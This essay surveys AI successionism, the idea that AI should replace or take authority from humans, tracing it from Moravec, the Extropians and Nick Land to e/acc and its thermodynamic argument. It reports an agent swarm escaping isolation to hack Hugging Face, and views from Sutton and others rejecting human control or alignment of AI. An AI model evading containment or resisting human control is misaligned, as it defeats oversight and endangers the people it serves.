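# Longtermism, effective accelerationism and the idea of AI successors among Silicon Valley founders

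## What longtermism, effective accelerationism and AI succession mean

AI successionism is the view that artificial minds should take over from humans in directing civilisation, or at least that nobody needs to prevent this. Some founders, investors and researchers in and around Silicon Valley hold a version of it. Commentators often link it with two better-known bodies of thought: longtermism, a moral view about the far future, and effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. The links are real, but many longtermists and accelerationists do not want an AI successor.

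In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, as did people from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to stay a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

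That reply is decent evidence about how common the view is. Samuel calls it "not a fringe view", but an organiser who invites people to discuss worthy successors will mostly get people who like the idea, and some may attend without agreeing, as Carson did. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo wrote from San Francisco that successionism did not seem popular or common even there, though she had overheard people defend it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay on why such ideas appeal to people who build AI, likewise treats them as a less common way of easing the tension between building AI and recognising its dangers. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes a niche position with influential believers, which seems about right.

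### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a system could draft a contract, find the fault in a payroll program and learn a job that nobody had trained it for. "Superintelligence" means a system far better than people, though Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the term has no precise definition. Arguments about succession are mostly about superintelligence, since hardly anyone proposes to leave the future to an AI that is only about as intelligent as people.

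Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity want. Singal describes a failure of alignment in July 2026, when a swarm of agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another worked out how to communicate and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Most people in the field want better alignment, but the successionists Samuel describes think it is wrong even to try to align machines with human values, because the machines might turn out to be morally superior to us.

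An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment-science lead put the odds of AI killing humanity within the next decade at over 10 percent. Humanity could also lose its potential without anyone dying if nothing important could ever get better, such as under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. The word "potential" is ambiguous. A successionist can argue that brilliant AI heirs would fulfil humanity's potential, while someone who cares about people in particular will answer that their extinction is the loss the definition was meant to describe.

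Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. An effective altruist might compare charities by deaths prevented per dollar and fund the best one, wherever it operates. In the usual account, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started EA in 2011, influenced by Peter Singer's 1972 argument about what people owe to the world's poor. Public Seminar (2026) objects that this account leaves out EA's roots in AI circles, and points to the blogs on rationalism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

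Longtermism, which developed within EA, is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument for it rests on how long that future could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, quotes Ord as saying that "trillions of years lie ahead of us". If that is even roughly possible, a small improvement in the odds of civilisation surviving this century could outweigh a large benefit to people alive today. A longtermist might therefore fund defences against an engineered pandemic before funding a hospital.

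Accelerationism is a family of views that call for intensifying capitalist and technological change. If software were putting clerks out of work, an accelerationist would push the automation further. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and calls for the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as Based Beff Jezos and describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

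Much of the public support for e/acc has been jokey and has taken little commitment. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media bio, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Samuel counts both as signs that prominent tech figures now support e/acc. They show that the two men like speed, or want to appear to, but neither man said who should be in charge in the end.

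Successionism has a strong and a mild form. A researcher from a major AI company expressed the strong form to Samuel at drinks after the symposium, saying it was fine if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award in 2025, is closer to the mild form in the Wall Street Journal essay. He compares AIs to children, asks whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing, and questions the assumption that people should want to control AI.

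### How fast, and who directs the future afterwards

How fast to build advanced AI and who should direct the future once it exists are separate questions, though people often argue as if answering the first settled the second. Some people want to build it quickly and others slowly, and each group includes people who want humans to stay in control and people who would hand control to AI.

| | People direct the future | AI directs the future |
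|---|---|---|
| Build fast | Leading OpenAI investors: slowing AI would condemn millions of people to needless suffering | Guillaume Verdon: help the universe towards greater intelligence, on any substrate |
| Build more slowly | Dario Amodei: limit how freely AI builds new AI, and govern it democratically | Dan Faggella: bring about an heir that deserves to steer the future |

The investors' argument concerns human patients and human poverty, so it doesn't support an AI successor, even though it favours the same pace as Verdon. In a November 2026 statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints at length in *Being Against Handoverism*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He added that people may want limits on using AI to build the next generation of AI, because it could improve faster than they can control or adjust to. Axios' *Labs are begging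 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found other executives and researchers also urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose a restraint that they could not safely manage alone.

"More slowly" is relative, since Anthropic is still building frontier models. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the harsher criticism that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all.

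Faggella's place in the table reflects his wish for a *worthy* successor, which gives him a reason to wait until something meets that standard. On his interview show, The Trajectory, he explores which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. By his standard, too, an AI that wiped out humanity and then did nothing of value would be a failure.

The left-hand column may not be open to anyone who builds superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks that every plan he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, either amounts to letting AIs take charge or is at least as bad. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He thinks people could in principle use AI to monitor AI and keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones can't endanger the world, though he expects the present path to fail.

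This matters when interpreting what people in the industry say, because a forecast can sound like an endorsement. An employee of a big AI lab told Teslo that once superintelligence arrived, he could see no other option for humanity than rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. But he also told her, "It's not my preferred outcome." In a survey that covered only expectations, he would have been counted as a successionist.

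Longtermism alone does not imply that AI should succeed humanity. To reach that conclusion, a longtermist must also accept that digital minds can matter morally as much as human ones, that a civilisation run by AI would contain more of what is valuable, and that it is permissible to displace people to get there. For a longtermist who rejects any of these premises, the enormous importance of the far future is a reason for extreme caution, because a botched AI could ruin all of it.

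The American Scholar, however, sees some pressure toward successors in the word "us" in Ord's promise. Bodies that need oxygen, water and food can't reach other galaxies, so a future on that scale seems to require beings unlike present humans. Yet those beings might be altered humans, or people might accept a future that doesn't extend to other galaxies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest on Faggella's show, treats AI as tools that could help people become clearer thinkers and better philosophers, which is a way to care about the long run without choosing a successor.

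The e/acc call for speed is compatible with almost any view of who should benefit. Someone who wants cures ten years sooner can support e/acc and expect people to stay in charge throughout. Verdon's own version comes much closer to succession. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to the movement whether intelligence runs on living tissue or on something else. Taken strictly, that is indifference rather than a preference for machines. But a person who wants maximum speed and does not mind which substrate wins has no reason to step in if machines begin to take over, and that already amounts to the mild form of successionism. Verdon therefore plausibly counts as a successionist in this mild sense, though putting the e/acc label in a profile is not enough to make someone else one.

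### Replacement, merger and handover

In a replacement, AI takes humanity's place and humans die out or become marginal. In a merger, humans join with machines, through implants or by copying minds into computers. In a handover, humans live on but deliberately give AI lasting authority over their affairs.

Samuel heard people at the same table defend replacement and merger. The AI company researcher was content for humans to disappear, while a biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people. Humans would then take it "off the leash" and let it control its own evolution and humanity's. The biologist accepted that only a select group of people would make it through.

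Émile Torres (2026), who coined the acronym TESCREAL with Timnit Gebru for a bundle of Silicon Valley ideologies, objects to the word "successionism" in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres argues that journalists who write only about successionists miss the people who reject autonomous machine successors and want to become posthuman themselves. Torres divides the wider programme into two steps: creating or becoming a new posthuman species, then replacing humanity with it. Torres calls support for only the first step the "coexistence view" and support for both the "replacement view", but argues that coexistence would not last because posthumans running the world would have no use for biological humans who consumed resources.

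The complaint about vocabulary is valid, so merger needs its own name. The argument that coexistence must collapse is weaker evidence of anyone's motives, because it is a prediction about how posthumans would behave. Someone who doubts it can want enhancement, or even uploading, without wanting anyone to die out.

Handover appears to have more support than replacement. Teslo found it "alarmingly common" among people who want humanity to survive, including some who work full time towards that goal. Michael Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026) describes control passing "gently, and by choice". The blogger Scott Alexander has sketched several versions. In the one Teslo thinks he prefers, people first become confident that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo reserves "successionism" for people who would accept humanity's disappearance. Under the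 broader definition, an AI with permanent authority over living humans is also a successor, so a writer who calls "successionism" rare and one who says it is spreading may be counting different people.

Delegating a job to AI is different from handing authority over to it. In his statement, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* also carries, Amodei says that an AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug is not running the world. The distinction is harder to apply to AI research. Building the next model is an ordinary task until the people nominally in charge no longer understand the result, and by then they may be unable to take the authority back.

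### What kinds of evidence there are

Manifestos and posts give a person's own words, but their meaning is not always clear. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts up a larger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post along with the reaction of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, but Musk's boast was only one sentence long, and he did not add what should happen to humans afterwards.

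Interviews are better for this because the interviewer can ask a follow-up question. When Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments". She asked whether he meant handing over the company. He said he didn't know about handing it over, and spoke of oversight or joint governance, which is much less than giving up the technology.

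Second-hand reports can reveal opinions that nobody will voice in public, but they are only as reliable as the people who pass them on. In November 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should safely hand authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report and the company's denial. Mowshowitz suspects that the story repeats a claim OpenAI often spreads. Amodei's rejection is on the record and consistent with his essays, so the report is poor evidence of his views, though it could still be right about some of his staff.

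Court records are useful because lawyers can force a company to disclose documents it never wrote for the public. According to Axios, as quoted by Obsolete, a slide that surfaced in litigation described Anthropic's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in ...". It was a product vision slide from several years ago, and nobody can treat it as company policy without knowing who wrote it and how seriously they meant it.

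An investment is better evidence of someone's beliefs than a statement, because it costs money, but investors usually have more than one motive. Tan and Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who promotes self-governing "network states", both invested in Verdon's company, which aims to build the world's most efficient computers. An investor could back it out of sympathy for e/acc, or simply because efficient computers would sell very well during an AI boom.

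## The idea of machine heirs before 2022

Engineers were writing about machines as humanity's heirs more than forty years before Verdon founded e/acc. A few philosophers in Britain later reached a similar idea through French theories of capitalism. The engineers mostly hoped that the heirs would keep what people value, but Nick Land, the best known of the philosophers, made no such promise.

### Moravec's mind children

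Hans Moravec, then at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, began *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) by estimating how far computers lagged behind brains. He defined a device's computing power as log₂ N ÷ t, where N is the number of states it could move to next and t is the time one move takes. By this measure, a brain with 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, has a power of 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10, a common research computer, managed about 10 million. He called the gap roughly a millionfold and expected falling prices to close it by the start of the twenty-first century, at least for buyers who could spend ten million dollars.

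Moravec's estimate was less reliable than it looked, because a device can run through a great many states without thinking. A million PDP-10s would carry out about a million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), but *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a later Moravec essay on Ray Kurzweil's website, puts the human brain at almost 100 million. This increase weakens his timetable much more than his argument about heirs, which needs machines to catch up eventually but not by a particular date.

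Moravec argued that machines as clever as people would outcompete them in the same ecological niche, because the machines would cost less to make and maintain, would never tire, and could work in space without air or warmth. He asked why any sane person wouldn't delay them as long as possible, and gave two answers. A country that stopped developing them on its own would lose to its rivals, militarily or economically. If the whole species stopped, a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would sooner or later destroy it, because only a large and growing culture can keep dealing with such dangers. He concluded that development should go ahead, and that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe."

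Moravec's second answer starts from the danger that humans will die out, but ends with a machine civilisation that preserves human culture and leaves humans behind. He knew this and offered the consolation that the machines would "certainly" take along everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes, and could even reconstitute a human community if the occasion arose. He gave no reason for this certainty, though the whole case for welcoming the machines depends on it.

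Moravec described another route for people who didn't want their creations to surpass them. A robot surgeon models a small clump of a patient's neurons on a computer, wires the model in, and lets the patient switch back and forth to check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the clump and goes on to the next, until the whole mind runs on the machine and the old body can be discarded. This complete merger of person and machine would not preserve the individual for long, because Moravec expected uploaded people to swap memories and skills so freely that their separate identities would dissolve into larger, communal egos.

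Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) brought these ideas to a wide readership and supplied the family metaphor that successionists still use. He called the process a "genetic takeover", a term he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began in clay crystals before organic molecules took over heredity. Libraries and computers already store much of the culture that humans pass on. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies. He wrote that humanity would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

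Moravec's later version, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), is kinder to people. He expected four generations of robots, each lasting a decade, to progress from reptile-scale computing around 2000 to human-scale reasoning by 2040. Taxes on robot companies would fund a pension for everyone, and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth. Only humans would ever have the vote, and companies would have the law built into their software. People would direct only Earth, leaving everything else to their heirs. Anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth.

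The arrangement seems unlikely to last. Moravec himself expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame" economy, and the built-in laws to fade as the machines out there redesigned themselves. He also thought an entity that fell behind its neighbours was likely to be eaten. He proposed a planetary defence and relied on reputation, since beings who live for ever have good reason to deal honestly with one another. But that protects partners who have something to trade, and humans living on pensions might have nothing to offer.

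The same essay says that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. Faggella used the phrase "worthy successor" to name his 2025 symposium, though he may not have taken it from Moravec. We have stronger evidence that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed from Moravec. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) used Moravec's term "mind children" for minds that would think a million times faster than people do.

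### Extropians, Kurzweil, de Garis and Schmidhuber

The Extropians' main aim was the rescue of individuals, which Moravec had treated as an afterthought. They took their name from "extropy", the supposed opposite of entropy. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. The Observer (1995) listed Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek and Nietzsche among their sources and reported that they had their own handshake and often adopted new names. Max More, who ran the Extropy Institute, was born Max O'Connor. Moravec's influence on them is documented, since their journal, *Extropy*, printed his essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" in 1993.

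*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1992) put "boundless expansion" first, meaning more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of natural and biological limits. Another principle, which the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy* preserves, was "spontaneous order", or decentralised and voluntary coordination. The Extropians wanted to become posthuman themselves, without government interference, and neither principle involved machines replacing humans.

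The Extropians' mailing list may have mattered more than their creed. Max More used it to revise the principles in public. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked subscribers to criticise a draft that expanded the principles from five to seven, and by October he had replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted to the list in the 1990s and later became leading voices on the dangers of superintelligence. The list shaped people who now disagree bitterly, so having belonged to it is weak evidence of whether someone wants an AI successor.

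The hope of uploading has persisted since the Extropy Institute closed. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a recent Silicon Valley dinner where, according to one guest's paraphrase, the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil, an inventor and later a Google engineer, argued that progress speeds up exponentially because each generation of technology helps to build the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits another takes over. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. The singularity, a term he took from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, would follow in 2045, when change would become so fast that people could keep up only by merging with their machines. Kurzweil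 insisted that the resulting civilisation would still be human, even though most of its thinking would happen outside biological brains. But if anything that descends from human technology counts as human, then replacement is impossible by definition, which doesn't address the worry about what would happen to people with bodies.

Hugo de Garis, who built experimental "artificial brains" in Japan and elsewhere, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that the great political division of this century would be over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines trillions of times more capable than people. He called the supporters Cosmists, for whom creating such beings is something like a religious calling, and the opponents Terrans, who would object that nobody could guarantee an artilect would treat humans any better than humans treat insects. Since the Terrans could win only by acting before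 the artilects existed, de Garis expected them to strike first, in a war that would kill billions. People who tried to avoid the choice by adding machine parts to their own brains would look like artilects to the Terrans and become targets too.

De Garis called himself a Cosmist, with misgivings. He was candid that a Cosmist, in his sense, accepts a real chance of human extinction and goes ahead anyway. His prediction of war is much less convincing, because such a war would need mass movements on both sides, and almost nobody outside AI circles had heard of the question when he wrote.

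Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter invented a neural network design that speech recognition and translation systems later relied on. In talks and interviews during the 2010s, Schmidhuber said that humans would not remain the crown of creation and should be content to be a small step on the universe's way to greater complexity. He didn't expect a war between humans and AIs. He thought advanced AIs would move out into space, where most matter and energy are, and take more interest in one another than in people.

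Schmidhuber's forecast is reassuring only if the machines leave Earth alone. His calm also depends on approving of the direction of cosmic history, but a person could accept the whole forecast and still think it terrible news. Even so, a leading figure in the field was saying publicly that human primacy would end and that this was fine.

### Land and capitalism as an intelligence

The philosophical line starts with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Their word "deterritorialisation" means untying something from the fixed place, role or meaning that custom gave it. In a traditional village, for example, custom might determine who works which field and who eats what. When a factory opens nearby, a villager can work for a stranger and spend the wages on anything. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism did more of this untying than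 any earlier system, but also kept tying people down again to the family, the nation and the commodity, which they called "reterritorialisation".

Deleuze and Guattari then asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further the untying it had begun, which they suggested had perhaps not yet gone far enough. Accelerationists have relied heavily on this passage, but the suggestion was tentative, and Deleuze and Guattari wanted to free desire from capitalism's restraints, not to see capitalism win.

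Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, undoubtedly read Deleuze and Guattari closely. The editors' introduction to *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of his writings, traces how he reworked their *Anti-Oedipus*. In his early essays, Land argued that capitalism frees trade and migration but holds back their full effects by keeping kinship inside the family and the nation-state. He saw revolution as the release of what capitalism had held back, and assigned that role first to women, through a militant feminism, and by 1993 to capital itself.

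Deleuze and Guattari had described desire as a productive force that runs through people without belonging to them. Land recast that force in the language of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns down the heating because a room is too hot. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl. In Land's account, capital runs on positive feedback. Profit pays for machines, the machines bring in more profit, and the circuit gets better at solving problems without anyone being in charge of it. Land therefore considered capital an intelligence, and human beings the material it happened to be using.

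This is the basis of Land's best-known claim, from the 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", that the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". A fuller version of the passage adds that the invader must build itself "entirely from its enemy's resources", and by the enemy Land meant us. D'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, sees in this a near-mystical view of time, with effects running backwards to their causes. On a tamer reading, a process that feeds on its own results can look in hindsight as if its end point had arranged everything. Even then, positive feedback doesn't establish intelligence, since a housing bubble also feeds on itself and nobody thinks it is working towards a goal.

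E-flux's *Escape Velocities* objects that capitalism in practice has delivered slightly better consumer gadgets amid political inertia, rather than the dissolution Land predicted. Recent progress in AI makes the remark about gadgets look dated, but the rest of the objection has held up better, since the companies building AI still have human owners and mostly sell to human customers.

Land developed these ideas in and around the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group at Warwick that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction, jungle music and eventually the occult. According to the newsletter Ecstatic Integration, Sadie Plant, a theorist of women and technology, set it up without a large grant or official status, and Land became its dominant influence. But Spike Art Magazine names Land as the founder. Urbanomic, which published his collected writings, says accelerationism was still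 "inchoate" in the group's texts.

Moravec's essay about a worthy successor is dated May 1994, the same month Land presented "Meltdown" at a Warwick conference. The most quoted line of "Meltdown" is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Both men thought competition would drive the development of machine intelligence even if people wanted to stop it. But Moravec thought people should be glad, because the machines would be their children and would remember them. In a passage from his later book *Robot* that AbeBooks quotes, the machines "share our goals and values". In Land's account, the intelligence is not humanity's child, and it uses people while it needs them and owes them nothing afterwards.

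Land has the stronger argument on one point, because competition alone does not guarantee that the winners will value human works such as Shakespeare's. Someone would have to make them that way, and the rogue machines Moravec himself imagined in space show how easily they could lose that trait.

The similar conclusions of Land and Moravec do not show that one influenced the other. *Fanged Noumena*'s editors list Kant, Deleuze and Guattari, the cybernetician Norbert Wiener, William Gibson's novels and the film *Terminator* among Land's materials, but not Moravec or the Extropians. The two lines of thought clearly share an older source in cybernetics, which Moravec named as one of the starting points of research on thinking machines.

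### How accelerationism got its name

Land's writings of the 1990s did not carry the label "accelerationist", which the critic Benjamin Noys popularised as a criticism in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). He applied it to a group of French books from the 1970s, including *Anti-Oedipus*, written in the hope that capitalism would break down if its own destructive forces went far enough. To Noys this was a politics of "the worse the better", which left people to endure the damage while they waited for a liberation that capitalism had no tendency to bring.

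The people he was criticising, or their admirers, adopted the name. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing accelerationist manifesto that proposed taking over capitalist technology for socialist ends. Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, dismissed the attempt to separate technological acceleration from capitalism as artificial, and wrote that "Capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could." An anthology that Mackay and Avanessian edited in 2014 opens with a text from 1858 by Marx, presenting him as a forerunner of the movement, parts of which he may well have anticipated.

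Few people were reading Land at this stage. The first edition of *Fanged Noumena*, in 2011, ran to 1,000 copies, and its editors wrote that the texts had "languished in near-obscurity". The Paris End (2026) calls Vincent Lê's *Unknown Lands* the first book-length appraisal of Land. Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, years before the press began presenting Land as Silicon Valley's philosopher. Claims that Land shaped the thinking of AI's builders before 2022 therefore need more evidence than a similarity between his ideas and theirs. There is firmer evidence of his later standing. Sobchak notes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that the investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint", though admiring Land doesn't commit Andreessen to a future without people.

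## The physics argument for effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism began in late-night conversations on Twitter, sometimes with only five or ten people listening. Guillaume Verdon and a user called bayeslord talked about the meaning of life and the future of intelligence, and found they both disliked effective altruists and AI safety advocates. The name e/acc was meant to tease the altruists. Verdon told this story in a 2023 group conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*.

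Verdon and three other pseudonymous authors published the first newsletter about e/acc in May 2022. The physics argument followed on 10 July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points described in its introduction as "quickly put together". Verdon kept his name secret until December 2023, when Forbes used voice-matching software to identify him as a physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google, and he confirmed it. Since then he has defended e/acc on podcasts and in debates with critics such as the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, while running his computer company, Extropic.

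Bayeslord said in the 2023 conversation that the founders hadn't wanted to write long rebuttals, and that keeping their ideas vague had given critics less to attack. This vagueness also makes the *Notes* hard to test fairly, because readers have to supply some of the missing steps.

In the same conversation, Marc Andreessen said that the world needed much faster growth because its main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and asked whether that counted as e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon replied. Andreessen hadn't mentioned thermodynamics, so people can evidently belong to the movement without accepting the physics argument. But Verdon presents physics as the movement's foundation, and it leads him from wanting growth to not minding whether humans or machines continue it.

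### The argument of the "Notes"

Two terms from physics do most of the work. Free energy is energy that can still do something useful, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and it rises as free energy turns into waste heat. Put in order, the argument of the *Notes* goes like this:

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself so as to draw energy from its surroundings and preserve and copy itself.
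2. The universe therefore favours, exponentially, futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this, because more replicators use up free energy faster.
4. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation. It lets living things spot patterns that lead to resources, and beyond some scale it becomes conscious.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism, which moves resources to the useful ones, is itself a form of intelligence (a point the *Notes* credit to Nick Land).
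6. Such a system adapts fastest when its members vary a lot. Regulation and central control reduce the variation and so slow it down.
7. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
8. Intelligence owes no loyalty to biology, and will have to move to other materials to reach the stars.

The first six steps are claims about how the world works, and only at step 7 does anyone learn what to do about it.

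### England's bound

The *Notes* cite the physicist Jeremy England, who studied how much heat living things must give off. One bacterium readily divides into two, but two bacteria never turn back into one bacterium and some broth. In *Statistical physics of self-replication*, England (2013) started from an exact relation between this kind of one-way change and heat:

βΔQ = ln(P_forward ÷ P_reverse)

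ΔQ is the heat that a system releases along a particular path, and β is 1/kT, where kT is the temperature in energy units. The two probabilities are those of the path and of the same path run backwards. If a path is a thousand times more likely than its reverse, the system must release about 6.9 kT of heat (ln 1000 ≈ 6.9). The relation holds for a system in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature, even if an outside source drives the system, as long as the driving looks the same forwards and backwards in time.

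England then averaged over all the microscopic ways of getting from one replicator to two. Suppose a replicator copies itself at rate g, and a new copy turns back into its raw materials at rate δ. In a short time dt, the chance of copying is g dt and the chance that the new copy reverts is δ dt. Comparing the two gives England's bound:

Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs_tot is the total entropy produced per replication, which is the heat released divided by the temperature, plus any change in the entropy of the replicator and its ingredients.

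England applied the bound to a self-copying RNA molecule that the biochemists Lincoln and Joyce had developed. It doubles in about an hour, while half of the RNA in a sample takes about four years, or 35,000 hours, to break down in water. The minimum heat is ln 35,000, which is about 10.5, times RT, the thermal energy of a mole of molecules. RT is about 0.6 kilocalories at ordinary temperatures, so the minimum should be slightly over 6 kilocalories per mole. England reports 7, but the difference doesn't affect his point. Experiments suggest that the reaction releases about 10, so the molecule works fairly near the limit. DNA lasts about 30 million years by the figure England uses, which raises the minimum to 16. The same reaction releases less than that, so DNA couldn't copy itself this way in an hour.

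The bound sets the minimum heat a replicator must give off, but it gives no reason to expect a replicator to give off more. One that gave off ten times the minimum would still satisfy the inequality and might gain nothing from the extra heat.

England does come close to Verdon's view when he solves the formula for the fastest possible growth. If two replicators are otherwise alike, the one that gives off more heat has a higher maximum growth rate, though it need not reach that maximum. England also points out that a replicator can raise its maximum by being simpler or falling apart more easily. The bound depends only on the ratio g/δ, so a molecule that copies and decays ten times as fast has ten times the net growth for the same minimum heat per copy. Anyone who takes the formula as evidence that physics favours intelligence would therefore have to accept that it favours fragility too.

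The gut bacterium *E. coli* doesn't look like a product of a drive to dissipate energy either. In an early version of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), England estimated that a dividing bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat physics requires, which he found remarkably efficient.

In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) disputes even the minimum, accepting England's general method but arguing that no universal bound of this kind can exist. If a molecule X copies itself by using up an ingredient A, two X's must meet for the reaction to run backwards, so the reverse rate rises with the square of the number of X's. England's formula instead assumes that each copy reverts independently. If single X's often turned straight back into A, thermodynamics would require A to turn straight into X at a matching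 rate. Most X's would then form without any copying, so X would hardly be a replicator. Real replicators mostly decay in other ways, such as breaking down into waste, which have no fixed relation to the heat of copying.

This affects both of England's examples. For the RNA, he assumed that copying runs backwards more slowly than water breaks the molecule down. But Kolchinsky notes that when a by-product called pyrophosphate is plentiful, the reverse reaction can take about a minute per nucleotide, compared with about four years for breakdown by water. For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky used the observed death rate, about one in 2,000 per generation. The bound then requires less heat than a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The bacterium gives off tens of billions of times more, so the bound is too weak to be useful to biologists.

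The underlying relation is better supported. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived it by a different method and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. The dispute is about what it implies for living things, and neither side's position gives Verdon much support. If England is right, replication must release a minimum amount of heat, but Kolchinsky disputes that growth and decay rates determine even that minimum.

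### Dissipative adaptation

Dissipative adaptation, where the *Notes* begin, is separate from the bound, though it uses the same relation between heat and reversibility. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) defines it as the tendency, under a given outside source of energy, for the most likely and lasting states to be those that have absorbed exceptionally large amounts of work and then shed it as heat. An analogy is a tray of marbles in shallow hollows that someone keeps shaking. A marble that picks up enough energy hops over a ridge, loses the energy as it settles into a deeper hollow, and can't easily get back. After a while, the arrangement of the marbles reflects how the person has been shaking the tray.

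*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) works out what makes one outcome of such a process more likely than another. An outcome is more likely if it covers more microscopic arrangements, if fewer barriers stand in the way, and if reaching it gives off more heat without much fluctuation. These effects add up in the logarithm of the probability, so the probability changes exponentially with each of them. If two outcomes are alike except that reaching the first gives off 2 kT more heat, the first is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, which is presumably the meaning of "exponentially favors" in the *Notes*. But if barriers also cut the first outcome's chances by a factor of e³, it is only 0.37 times as likely as the second, even though reaching it gives off more heat.

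Perunov and colleagues think there is a general tendency towards states that form by reliably absorbing and dissipating work. Among arrangements that are equally easy to reach, they expect the heat given off to vary greatly, so it would determine which arrangement the system tends towards. But this tendency assumes that other things are equal, which is seldom true in chemistry and biology.

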